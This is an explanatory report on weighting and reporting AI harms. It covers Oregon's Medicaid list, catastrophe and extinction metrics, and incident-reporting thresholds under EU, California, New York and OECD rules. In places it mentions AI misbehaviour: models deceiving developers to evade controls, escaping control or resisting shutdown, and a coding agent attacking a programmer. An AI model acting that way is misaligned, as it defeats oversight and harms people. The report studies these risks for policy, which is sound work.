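Officials in Oregon faced this problem in 1990, when the state's Health Services Commission drew up its first ranking of treatments for Medicaid. Its formula ranked them by cost per QALY, with health-state values from a telephone survey of about 1,000 residents. These are four entries from the list, with the figures that the physician David Hadorn published in *JAMA* in 1991:

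| Treatment | Gain in QALYs | Cost | Cost per QALY | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capping a tooth | 0.08 × 4 years = 0.32 | $38.10 | $119 | 371 |
| Surgery for ectopic pregnancy | 0.71 × 48 years = 34.1 | $4,015 | $118 | 372 |
| Splint for a jaw-joint disorder | 0.16 × 5 years = 0.80 | $98.51 | $123 | 376 |
| Appendectomy | 0.97 × 48 years = 46.6 | $5,744 | $123 | 377 |

An Oregon ranking of health services placed capped teeth above surgery for appendicitis and for ectopic pregnancy, which grows outside the womb, though both conditions can kill. Baker (1999), in lecture notes on an article by the physician David Eddy, puts caps "nearly as high" as the ectopic surgery rather than above it, but the two were practically tied. DiPrete and Coffman, who both worked on the state's health plan, write in *A Brief History of Health Services Prioritization in Oregon* that treatment for crooked teeth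 caused by thumb-sucking also ranked above moderately effective treatments for very serious conditions.

Oregon's formula equated one surgery for ectopic pregnancy with about 105 capped teeth, not with one. The state could cap 105 teeth for the price of one surgery, and at 0.32 QALYs each they would yield 33.6 QALYs, almost the same as the surgery's 34.1. Eddy pointed out that people judging such lists intuitively mostly compare one patient with another, and Daniels agrees that intuitions about one patient against many are much less developed.

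The commission withdrew the list amid heavy criticism, and people still disagree about what went wrong. Some blame the data. Tengs, Meyer and colleagues (1996), in *Oregon's medicaid ranking and cost-effectiveness*, found that the 1990 list had a rank correlation of 0.99 with Oregon's own cost-effectiveness figures but −0.08 with estimates from published economic studies. The commission had followed its formula, but its figures had almost no correlation with other researchers' results. According to a letter in *JAMA*, *Cost Containment in Oregon*, Eddy blamed errors in the cost data and imprecise descriptions of health states, but also thought the method left out the value people place on rescue.

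Others blame the rule itself. DiPrete and Coffman write that the formula could measure what it cost to remedy a condition but not how important it was to treat the condition at all. *Individual utilities are inconsistent with rationing choices* (1996) reports an experiment that supports them. Economics students valued several states of health, and the researchers used each student's answers to construct choices between groups of patients that should have seemed equally good. The students did not find them equally good, and valued treating the severely ill between ten and 100,000 times as much as their earlier answers implied. However, their choices also conflicted with each other. The same treatment could be ten times as beneficial according to one choice and a hundred times as beneficial according to another.

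Because the data were bad, the list is a poor test of what a careful sum would recommend. But better data wouldn't have removed the disagreement, because a sum will always rank tooth caps above surgery if they are cheap enough. The students' answers suggest that many people would object to that ranking even if the data were good, but not that they have a stable alternative in mind.

The commission's revised list, released in 1991, put treatments into 17 ranked categories. The first covered acute fatal conditions where treatment prevents death and brings full recovery, and the last covered treatment that brings little or no improvement. Costs now mattered only within a category. Haas and Hall explain in *The Oregon Plan* that such a list implies doing every heart operation before paying for a single hip replacement. But the order did not follow severity alone. Maternity care came second, ahead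 of fatal conditions from which patients don't fully recover, and commissioners moved some treatments by hand.

In 2006 the commission changed the method again, to a score that multiplies a category weight between 1 and 100 by ratings of impact, effectiveness and need. The State of Oregon's *Prioritization Methodology* places appendectomy in a category with a weight of 40, and DiPrete and Coffman report a weight of 95 for prevention. A high enough impact rating can make up for a lower category weight, so the categories no longer have strict priority. Oregon is preparing to stop using the list, according to the Oregon Health Authority's *Benefit Update Project*.

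### Four metrics applied to the same harms

A developer can turn these views into at least four metrics. Suppose it has time to repair only one of three faults. The first will kill a 40-year-old, a loss of 48 DALYs. The second will give ten 40-year-olds a permanent spinal injury below the neck, a loss of 14.2 DALYs each. The third will cause 100,000 people one day of distress, a loss of 0.00036 DALYs each using the GBD weight of 0.133 for moderate anxiety.

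| Metric | One death | Ten spinal injuries | 100,000 days of distress | Repair first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum, in DALYs | 48 | 142 | 36 | The injuries |
| Sum that ignores losses below 1 DALY per person | 48 | 142 | 0 | The injuries |
| Strict priority for the gravest grade | 1 death | No deaths | No deaths | The death |
| Separate totals by grade | 1 death | 10 lasting injuries | 100,000 brief harms | No ranking |

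If 400,000 people are distressed, the plain sum for the third fault rises to 146, which ranks it first. The rankings under the relevance line and strict priority don't change. The plain sum depends heavily on what "distress" means. The GBD weight is 0.030 for mild anxiety and 0.523 for severe anxiety, so the 100,000 days could equal anywhere from 8 to 143 DALYs. The NOHARM benchmark's weights of 1:8:24 imply the same kind of trade-off between many lesser harms and a few grave ones.

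A threshold of 1 DALY per person fits Kamm's test fairly well. Losing a leg at 40 amounts to about 1.9 DALYs, so it counts, while a headache doesn't. But if 100,000 people each lost 0.9 DALYs, the metric would score the total loss of 90,000 DALYs as zero. It would also give the same score to a chatbot that distresses 1,000 people for a day and one that distresses 100,000, if neither does anyone greater harm. A developer could fix the second problem by using harms below the threshold to break ties. The threshold should apply to the total harm the system does to each person, since otherwise someone it distressed every day for twenty years would never count.

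Strict priority is the hardest of the four to defend as a general rule. It would require repairing the first fault even if the second paralysed a million people, which almost nobody on either side of the philosophical debate would accept. But it needs no numerical weights, so it may suit a team that has to decide within minutes which report to open first.

Separate totals, like profiles, often don't settle the choice. The most practical approach is to publish them and calculate the plain sum twice, with and without the slight harms. In the table, repairing the fault that causes the spinal injuries comes out ahead both times, so the developer doesn't have to decide whether a day of distress is relevant when weighed against a death. With 400,000 distressed people, the two sums give different answers, and the developer has to decide that question and explain the decision.

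### Tiny weights and very large numbers of users

Even if adding up harms is right in principle, the total can be wrong because small errors in estimating slight harms add up across many people. Suppose a chatbot has a million users, and an analyst's estimate of their average health-state value over a year is off by 0.001. The total is then off by 1,000 QALYs, which is equivalent to 25 deaths if each death loses 40 QALYs. With a billion users, the same error is equivalent to 25,000 deaths.

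An error of 0.001, or about nine hours of healthy life per person over the year, is easy to make and very hard to detect. In the value set for England, slight problems with washing and dressing lower a person's health-state value by 0.050, so wrongly attributing such problems to the chatbot in 2% of users would produce this error. If health-state values have a standard deviation of 0.2, a trial would need about 630,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.001 at the usual 5% significance level.

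The problem is worse if the developer subtracts benefits from harms. A company could estimate that its chatbot makes each of a million users 0.001 better off and claim to have offset 25 deaths, and no study of realistic size could disprove the estimate. A metric that counts only harms, with benefits listed separately, prevents this offsetting.

Leaving out every slight harm gives each one a weight of zero, which is also an estimate and can be wrong. If a million users each lose 0.001 QALYs, the analyst misses a loss of 1,000 QALYs. This is a reason to distinguish two kinds of cut-off. A developer might ignore a harm because it thinks no number of such harms could outweigh a death, and better data wouldn't remove that reason. It might also ignore a harm because it can't measure it well enough to include it, which better data would fix.

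When the weight is this uncertain, the analyst can calculate the break-even weight, at which two repairs score the same. It is about 0.175 when comparing a day of distress for 100,000 people with one death at age 40. The GBD's uncertainty interval for the weight of moderate anxiety runs from 0.091 to 0.186, so the published evidence doesn't settle which fault is worse. If a million users each lost 25 minutes of healthy life, the total would equal the loss from that one death.

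## Rare catastrophes

The developer in the previous section knew exactly what each fault would do, but nobody knows that about the worst harms AI might cause, such as an epidemic started by someone who learned laboratory skills from a chatbot. To include the expected harm of such an epidemic in a total, an analyst has to estimate how likely it is and how many people it would kill. The analyst then has to decide whether it should count for more than its expected harm because so many people would die at once. That decision depends partly on values, so better forecasts alone won't settle it.

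### Heavy tails

Some losses have a heavy tail, meaning that rare, extreme events dominate the total. Deaths in wars and epidemics follow this pattern. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns that losses from AI agents could too, if developers make little effort to control the worst risks. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, analyses how sudden jumps in an AI system's behaviour could produce such a tail, but notes that there is little data on AI risk.

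Suppose, for illustration, that every fatal incident kills at least one person and that

P(more than n deaths) = 1/n^1.1

If deaths per fatal incident follow a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1.1 and a minimum of one death, the median is about 1.9 deaths but the mean is 11. Half of all expected deaths come from incidents that kill more than 1,024 people, and only one incident in 2,048 is that large. The MIT tracker data that Giudici and colleagues analysed cover 1,498 incidents. A record of that many fatal incidents from this distribution would have a 48% chance of containing none that large. The average would then probably be about 5.5 deaths, half the true figure, and an analyst could not detect the error from the record alone.

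Fitting a curve to the record still leaves the mean death toll uncertain. With 1,498 fatal incidents, a statistician could estimate the exponent to within about 0.06 either way, so the mean could be anywhere from 7 to 24. If the exponent were 1 or less, the mean would be infinite. Real death tolls can't exceed the world's population, but even with a limit of 8 billion, the mean in this example is still about 10. The actual data are much poorer, because most of the tracker's incidents injured nobody.

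Risk managers in finance often report the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average loss in, for example, the worst 1% of cases. In the example, the worst 1% of events start at 66 deaths and average about 720. If the deadliest events became ten times as deadly, the CVaR would rise, while the median and the 66-death cut-off would stay the same. But even a small change in the exponent has a large effect on the CVaR. Lowering it from 1.1 to 1.05 raises the CVaR from about 720 to 1,690, while the median only moves from 1.88 to 1.94. Analysts should also calculate the CVaR of yearly losses, since the CVaR per event doesn't fall when a developer halves the number of events.

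### Estimating what has not happened

Near misses are more common than disasters, so they can supply some of the missing data. When Mengesha and colleagues wrote, the OECD's monitor of AI news listed 5,312 hazards and 9,218 incidents. An analyst can multiply the yearly number of near misses by the chance that one of them turns into a disaster. If a company logs 50 serious near misses a year and one in 10,000 would have ended in disaster, the risk is 0.5% a year. But the one in 10,000 is a guess, and a rising count may just mean that the company has become better at noticing near misses.

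A causal risk model breaks the path to harm into steps and estimates each one. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine such models of cyberattacks, each with the same basic structure:

expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

In a hypothetical example, 100 groups each make 20 attempts a year. Each attempt has a 5% chance of success, and each success causes $200,000 of damage, so the total averages $20 million a year. If AI raises each of these four factors by 20%, the damage roughly doubles, because 1.2⁴ is about 2.07. Small increases in every factor can therefore produce a large increase in risk.

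Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts how much AI would change each factor in one of their risk models, which covers ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms. They then drew thousands of random values from the experts' ranges to get a distribution of total damage. The distribution was skewed enough that its mean lay above the middle half of the results, so a typical result would understate the expected damage. When they used language models in place of the experts, the probabilities were close to the experts', but the estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the risk models' exact numbers. The risk models are more useful for finding which step people disagree about.

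When records cover only ordinary failures, an analyst can add an assumed tail of extreme losses. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) uses the example of an AI-driven warehouse robot. Most of its failures follow the known pattern for older machines, but with a small probability ε the loss comes from a heavy-tailed distribution. The assumption is explicit, so others can change it, but the analyst still has to choose ε and the shape of the tail.

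### What experts expect

Experts can estimate the probability of a catastrophe directly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a survey of 46 experts in biosecurity or biology and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028 at 0.3%. This estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test. In a separate scenario, where AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the estimate was 1.25%. That figure fell to 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against misuse and DNA suppliers had to screen customers and orders.

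Most participants thought AI wouldn't match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. Their mistake was about AI's abilities rather than epidemics, though AI's abilities were the easiest part of the forecast to check.

The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* gave much higher figures. On average, they put the chance of catastrophe within five years at 10% or more for 18 of 24 types of AI risk if organisations carried on as usual. Losses of more than $100 billion counted as a catastrophe, as did more than a million deaths. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 85%. The risks overlap, so the estimates don't imply that figure, and they can't simply be added together either. The study describes them as beliefs, not measured frequencies.

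*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) argues that a single probability hides how much of an estimate rests on ignorance. Lohn asks experts to divide 100% between their certainty that a catastrophe will happen, their certainty that it won't, and what they don't know. An expert who answers 25%, 75% and 0% has firm views, while one who answers 0.1%, 0.3% and 99.6% knows almost nothing. Both have the same 1:3 ratio of evidence for and against, so both can state a probability of 25%, and their expected harm is the same. The difference is still useful to a developer because the second expert has much more reason to look for evidence before acting, if there is time.

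### A model of an AI-assisted epidemic

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) combines a causal model with expert judgement to study a scenario in which an individual or very small group engineers a virus and starts an epidemic. The model estimates how many people could do this, how many of them would try, how many attacks would succeed and spread, and how many people an epidemic would kill. Righetti compares a baseline with a future in which AI enables an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and helps attackers plan.

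| | Baseline | With AI help and no new safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| People able to engineer such a virus | 89,000 | 981,000 |
| Chance of an epidemic per year | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15–13%) |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |
| Expected deaths per year, reviewers' median | 2,000 (100–68,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) |

The brackets show 90% ranges. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their estimates broadly agreed with Righetti's, but their agreement is weaker support than eleven separate studies would be, because they all started from the same model.

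Righetti's figures for expected deaths are medians across the uncertainty in the model, so they give little weight to the top of the range. If that uncertainty is roughly lognormal (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), the mean is about four times the median. The mean increase due to AI would then be about 50,000 deaths a year, compared with a median of 12,000. A developer who wants to minimise expected deaths should use the mean, even though it depends heavily on the least certain part of the estimate.

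### Frequency-number curves

Safety regulators for dams and chemical plants have long had to deal with rare disasters. One of their main tools is the frequency-number curve, or FN curve, which shows how often accidents kill at least n people, for every n. They can compare it with a limit line:

frequency of accidents with n or more deaths ≤ C/nᵃ

C sets the limit for one death, and a sets how quickly the permitted frequency falls as the death toll rises. If a is 1, accidents with ten times as many deaths have to be ten times as rare. If a is 2, they have to be a hundred times as rare, which is a form of catastrophe aversion.

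The TU Delft textbook chapter *Safety Standards* gives the Dutch line for industrial sites as C = 0.001 and a = 2. *Environmental Project No. 1269*, a 2009 Danish review, found that European practice was converging on the same values. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, from Britain's workplace-safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), treats the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. Analysts often extend this single point into a line with a = 1.

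| Deaths | Dutch limit per year | British limit per year, extended |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 100,000 |

The two columns differ in legal force. Dutch officials can accept a site above their line if they justify it, while the British figure marks where risk becomes intolerable. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* describes a policy of not enforcing risk reduction when the risk is purely societal, arising only from the number of people who could die together. But large potential death tolls still affect what British companies have to spend. Companies can refuse a safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit, and HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports* quotes guidance that this judgement should reflect "large numbers of people being killed in one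 go".

These lines don't transfer well to AI. For a million deaths, the extended British line allows a frequency of 1 in 100 million a year, and the Dutch line allows 1 in a million billion. No developer could show that a risk was that small, and Righetti's baseline for epidemics exceeds both limits even before AI adds any risk. The curves are still useful without a limit line, because a system whose curve is lower at every death toll is safer whatever weights are used, as with counts at each severity grade.

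### Extra weight for large disasters

An analyst can build catastrophe aversion into a metric by scoring each event as deathsᵃ, with a above 1. If a is 1.2, one event that kills 100 people scores 251, while 100 separate deaths score 100. Dutch flood engineers proposed a related rule that adds three standard deviations to the expected number of deaths. A 1% chance of one death and a 0.01% chance of 100 deaths both have an expected value of 0.01 deaths, but they score about 0.31 and 3.01 under this rule.

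The best argument for giving large disasters extra weight is that they can destroy people's ability to recover. If 500 towns each lose one resident, their hospitals, schools and businesses keep running. If one town of 1,000 people loses 500, it may stop functioning, and some survivors may die for lack of care. The same could happen to a country after an epidemic, or after a cyberattack that cut off power for months.

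This is a good reason to count the consequences of a collapse, but a poor reason to use an exponent. An analyst can estimate the later deaths and lost livelihoods and add them to the total, and applying an exponent as well would count them twice. An exponent also depends only on the death toll, although 500 deaths in a large city do far less damage to its institutions than 500 deaths in a small town.

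*Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* (Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1984) argues that the evidence doesn't justify any formula based only on the number of deaths. One reason is that people treat accidents as signals of future trouble. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant killed nobody at the time, yet it led to costly new rules and stronger opposition to nuclear power. Likewise, a harmless incident in which a developer couldn't shut down its own system might deserve more attention than a fatal crash with a well-understood cause. A metric based on deathsᵃ would give the harmless incident a score of zero for any positive a.

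Giving extra weight to larger events can also lead to more deaths. With an exponent of 1.2, a developer minimizing its score would prevent one event that kills 100 people rather than 200 separate deaths, so 100 more people would die. If deaths follow the Pareto distribution above, any exponent of 1.1 or more makes the expected score infinite. Capping each event at 8 billion deaths makes the score finite, but with an exponent of 2, more than 90% of it comes from events that kill over a billion people, and the developer's work on smaller events would hardly affect the total.

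### Equal risks and catastrophe aversion

Catastrophe aversion can also conflict with fairness. Keeney (1980), in *Equity and Public Risk*, showed that someone who scores outcomes by the number of deaths and prefers to share risks equally can't also be averse to catastrophes. The table shows why for two people, Ann and Ben, with three situations scored as deathsᵃ.

| Situation | Ann's and Ben's risks | Possible deaths | Score, a = 0.5 | Score, a = 1 | Score, a = 2 |
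|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann is certain to die | 100% and 0% | Always 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A separate coin toss for each | 50% and 50% | 0 (25%), 1 (50%) or 2 (25%) | 0.85 | 1 | 1.5 |
| One coin toss decides who dies | 50% and 50% | Always 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The expected number of deaths is one whether Ann is certain to die or Ann and Ben each face a separate coin toss that decides whether they die. Someone who wants them to share the risk will prefer the coin tosses. If n deaths receive a harm score of nᵃ, the tosses have an expected score of ½ + ¼ × 2ᵃ and Ann's certain death has a score of 1, so the tosses score lower only if a is below 1. Someone averse to catastrophes will prefer Ann's certain death because the tosses create a 25% chance that both die, and that preference requires a to be above 1.

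Equal treatment and catastrophe aversion can both favour the single coin toss over Ann's certain death, because the toss gives Ann and Ben equal risks with no chance that both die. The conflict arises because Keeney compares independent risks and the score ignores who dies. A metric that recorded each person's risk as well as the number of deaths could distinguish the single toss from Ann's certain death. *Equity Axioms for Public Risks* moves towards such a metric by considering all four combinations of life and death for two people, but it finds that its six principles of equity can't all hold at once.

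*Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk* tested people's preferences by comparing the certain death of one unidentified person in a group of N with an independent risk of 1/N for each member. Most respondents were catastrophe averse and chose the single certain death. If everyone is equally likely to be the victim, each person's risk is 1/N in both cases, so this choice doesn't show that respondents cared little about equal risks.

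A developer therefore has little reason to adopt a general exponent. It would do better to include the consequences of social collapse in expected harm, publish the FN curve, and report separately who bears the risk.

### Extinction

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everyone. Most people think the larger difference is between peace and the war that kills 99%. Parfit thought the difference between 99% and 100% was much greater, because the survivors could rebuild and humanity might last for hundreds of millions more years.

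A metric that counts only people alive today can't reflect this view. With a population of 8 billion, the two wars cause 7.92 and 8 billion deaths, so extinction scores only 1% worse. DALYs have the same limitation because they add up the years that living people lose. Catastrophe aversion doesn't solve this, since even an exponent of 2 makes extinction only about 2% worse.

Counting future people removes the limit, but extinction then outweighs every other harm. If 100 million people were born each year for a million years, extinction would prevent 100 trillion lives. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction would then count as 100 million lost lives, about 7,000 times the 14,000 yearly deaths in Righetti's AI scenario. The number of lives at stake also depends on dangers unrelated to AI. If these had a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year, humanity would last only about 1,000 years on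 average, and the number would fall to 100 billion. Discounting future births at 3% a year would instead reduce it to 3.3 billion, but would treat a person born in 500 years as far less important than one born today.

Some philosophers reject this calculation because people who are never born don't lose anything. On that view, extinction is terrible because 8 billion people die, and perhaps also because it ends everything they hoped to pass on. Others think a future full of good lives has value even though its absence would wrong nobody. A harm metric can't settle this dispute, and a developer shouldn't hide its answer inside a severity weight. The developer could instead list the estimated probability of extinction on a separate line, with the evidence for it.

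### Tiny probabilities of vast harm

When the stakes are large enough, even tiny probabilities can determine a decision. With 100 trillion future lives at stake, a repair with a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing extinction counts as saving 100 lives. By that count, an engineer should choose it over a repair that is certain to save 50 people. But nobody can tell a one-in-a-trillion chance from one in a thousand trillion, and at the lower probability the repair would count as saving only a tenth of a life.

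The economist Martin Weitzman found a more extreme version of the problem in climate economics. In his 2009 "dismal theorem", uncertainty about extreme warming has such a heavy tail, and the worst losses are so great, that the expected loss is infinite. Society should then give up almost anything for a small reduction in the risk. The result holds only if losses can grow without limit. If an economist caps them, the answer can depend mostly on the cap chosen.

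*A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, by Beckstead and Thomas, shows why such conclusions are hard to avoid. Suppose a developer is offered a series of trades, each of which makes a safety measure 10% less likely to work but lets it prevent ten times as much harm. Every trade looks worthwhile, but after 200 of them the measure has less than a one-in-a-billion chance of working. The developer can accept them all, which seems reckless. It can refuse one, giving up a tenfold gain to avoid a small drop in probability. Or it can deny that "better than" is transitive, as some do in response to Norcross's chain from death to headaches. In *In Defense of Fanaticism*, Hayden Wilkinson argues for accepting all the trades, mainly on the grounds that the alternatives are worse.

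One way to prevent small probabilities from producing unlimited scores is to cap the severity of any event. But if the cap is a billion deaths, an intervention that cuts the death toll of a war from six billion to two billion gets no credit. If the cap applies instead to the total across all events, the value of preventing a new disaster depends on how many people died in earlier ones.

The other common response is to ignore probabilities below some threshold, such as one in a million, as most people do with the chance of a meteorite hitting their house. The result then depends on how the analyst divides up the risks. Suppose a system has 1,000 separate faults, and each has a one-in-two-million chance of killing a million people. If the analyst assesses them one at a time, every fault falls below the threshold and the total expected harm is counted as zero. Together, the faults have about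 a 1 in 2,000 chance of causing a disaster, and their expected harm is 500 deaths.

*Exceeding Expectations* (2018) proposes replacing expected value with stochastic dominance. Under this rule, one option is clearly better only if its FN curve is no higher than the other's at any level of harm and lower at some. The repair that might prevent extinction doesn't dominate the one that saves 50 people, so the engineer may choose either. The rule avoids recklessness, but it often can't rank options whose curves cross, which is the case where a developer most needs guidance.

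A similar problem arises when people are unsure which moral theory is right, because a theory they think unlikely can determine their decision if the stakes are high enough under that theory. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) shows that taking the median of the theories' evaluations completely avoids this problem, and that dropping the most extreme evaluations before averaging partly avoids it. An analyst could combine experts' estimates of harm in the same way. But if two experts out of eleven have good evidence of a disaster, the median stays the same however high their estimates are.

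These puzzles concern probabilities too small for anyone to estimate. They don't justify leaving out an epidemic with a 1% chance of happening each year, which has a 33% chance of happening at least once in 40 years. An analyst should include such risks in expected harm and give a range for the estimate. Some risks are so small that the evidence can't distinguish one probability from another a thousand times smaller. It is more honest to list these separately than to let an arbitrary figure determine the total.

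## Thresholds for reporting an incident

Current incident laws don't require companies to add up weighted harms. Companies have to report any incident that reaches a reporting threshold, which works as a severity weight with only two values:

w(s) = 0 if s is below T

w(s) = 1 if s is at or above T

A reporting threshold gives an incident a weight of 1 if its severity s reaches the threshold T and 0 otherwise, so the sum of the weights is the number of reports. Setting a threshold for one kind of harm only requires ranking incidents by severity. But a law that covers several kinds needs a threshold for each, and lawmakers who set them are deciding that, say, one death and a certain amount of property damage both deserve a report.

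Counting harms below a reporting threshold as zero has a practical purpose, whether or not there is a good philosophical case for ignoring small harms. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, draw on nine safety-critical industries and warn that a low threshold can flood officials with useless reports. Loopholes lead to too few reports. Some US states exempted encrypted data from their rules on reporting data breaches, and companies then stayed silent even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. Consumer complaints about breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole.

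### The European Union

Under the EU AI Act's *Article 73*, providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, must report serious incidents to national authorities. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to any of these harms:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
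- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Providers have 15 days to report an incident after they learn of it. They have 10 days if someone died, and 2 if the incident disrupted critical infrastructure or was a "widespread infringement" affecting people in several countries. The deadlines therefore aren't ordered by severity, since a provider has to report a destroyed power substation sooner than a death.

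The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) explains that serious harm to health can include a hospital stay, a temporary impairment of a body function, or a psychological disease that impairs everyday life. A broken forearm that heals in six weeks would probably count. It amounts to about 0.003 DALYs, compared with 48 for a death at age 40, so two incidents that each produce one report can differ in severity by a factor of about 15,000.

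For property, the Commission looks mainly at whether the damage makes an object unusable for its purpose, and says the damage should exceed 5% of the purchase price. €4 million of damage to a €100 million building could not pass this test, although a ruined €200 phone could. The Commission also lists other factors, such as the effect on people's livelihoods. The Act doesn't require breaches of rights to be serious, but the Commission would limit reporting of them to significant interference on a large scale. One unfair rejection by a hiring system is therefore probably not enough for a report, even though one hospital stay can be.

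Article 73 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has since amended the Act. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) describes the amendment as mostly a way to buy time. According to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026), the main requirements for standalone high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027, and others start in August 2028. It isn't clear that the delay covers Article 73, so a cautious provider would act as if the duty already applied. Developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk have had a separate duty under Article 55 since August 2025 to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

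### California and New York

The State of California's *California SB 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. Four kinds of event qualify:

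- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's parameters, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

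A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. The 50-person threshold applies only to catastrophic risks. Incidents involving stolen parameters or loss of control are reportable if even one person is injured, and deception is reportable without any injury.

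The catastrophic threshold counts deaths and serious injuries equally and excludes violations of rights. It equates 51 deaths or serious injuries with $1 billion of damage, or about $20 million per person. At the US Department of Transportation's values, 51 deaths are worth $724 million, but 51 injuries of AIS grade 3 ("serious") are worth only $76 million. The threshold also doesn't add casualties and damage together, so an incident with 50 deaths and $900 million of damage falls below it, although the total harm at the same rates is $1.6 billion.

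The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, repeats California's definitions but shortens the normal reporting deadline to 72 hours. The 72 hours can start once a developer has good reason to believe an incident has occurred. The law applies from 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

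### The OECD and developers' own thresholds

The OECD's definitions create no legal duties, though the European Commission wants incident monitoring under the AI Act to align with the OECD's framework where possible. The OECD's definition of a "serious incident" closely matches the EU's, except that the OECD requires a breach of rights to be serious. Its definition of an ordinary "incident" includes any injury to health and any violation of human rights. The highest category in Perset and Aranda's 2024 paper for the OECD is the "AI disaster", a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its ability to cope. This threshold depends on the community affected, so 500 deaths could be a disaster in a small town but not in a large country.

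SB 53 also requires large developers to publish how they assess whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The harms that developers name in their frameworks are much larger than those in incident laws. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic used similar figures in its first Responsible Scaling Policy (2023). Treating 1,000 deaths as equivalent to $100 billion in damage implies $100 million per death, about seven times the Department of Transportation's figure. Developers use these definitions to decide which capabilities need safeguards, so the thresholds apply before anyone has been harmed.

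| Threshold | Deaths and injuries | Money or property | Rights | Must harm have happened? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU serious incident | One death or serious injury | Serious property damage | Large-scale breach, in the draft guidance | Yes |
| California and New York, catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | Over $1 billion | Not counted | Yes |
| California and New York, stolen parameters or lost control | One death or bodily injury | Not counted | Not counted | Yes |
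| California and New York, deception by a model | None needed | None needed | Not counted | No |
| OECD serious incident | One death or serious injury | Serious property damage | Serious violation | Yes |
| OpenAI's severe harm (2025) | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Not counted | No |

### A stress test with ten incidents

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, built a set of criteria for deciding which AI incidents need international attention, then applied it to ten real cases. An assessor works through eight criteria:

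1. Was AI a cause?
2. Is the incident outside the rules' scope, for example because it is military?
3. Did a model help with a weapon of mass destruction, did someone steal its parameters, or did its developer lose control? If so, escalate at once.
4. Does the incident share a cause with earlier ones? If so, assess them together.
5. Has harm in a recognised category reached level 4 or 5 on a five-level severity scale?
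6. Does containing the harm require several countries to cooperate?
7. Will permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness elsewhere?

The outcome is to escalate the incident, send an alert or discard the case.

| Incident | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| State-sponsored hackers use Claude Code for espionage | Escalate | Immediate trigger |
| Grok users create sexual deepfakes on a mass scale | Escalate | Assessed as a cluster |
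| Psychological harm linked to chatbots | Escalate | Assessed as a cluster |
| Influence campaigns funded by Russian military intelligence | Escalate | Common pattern, spread across borders |
| Russian-linked websites plant propaganda in AI training data | Escalate | Common pattern, spread across borders |
| An AI agent platform exposes 1.5 million access tokens | Alert | Near miss |
| A coding agent publicly attacks a programmer who rejected its work | Alert | Warning sign without severe harm |
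| Alleged plot to use the poison ricin | Discard | AI's role unconfirmed |
| Israeli military targeting systems | Discard | Military exclusion |
| OpenAI allegedly fails to warn police about a future school shooter | Discard | AI not a cause |

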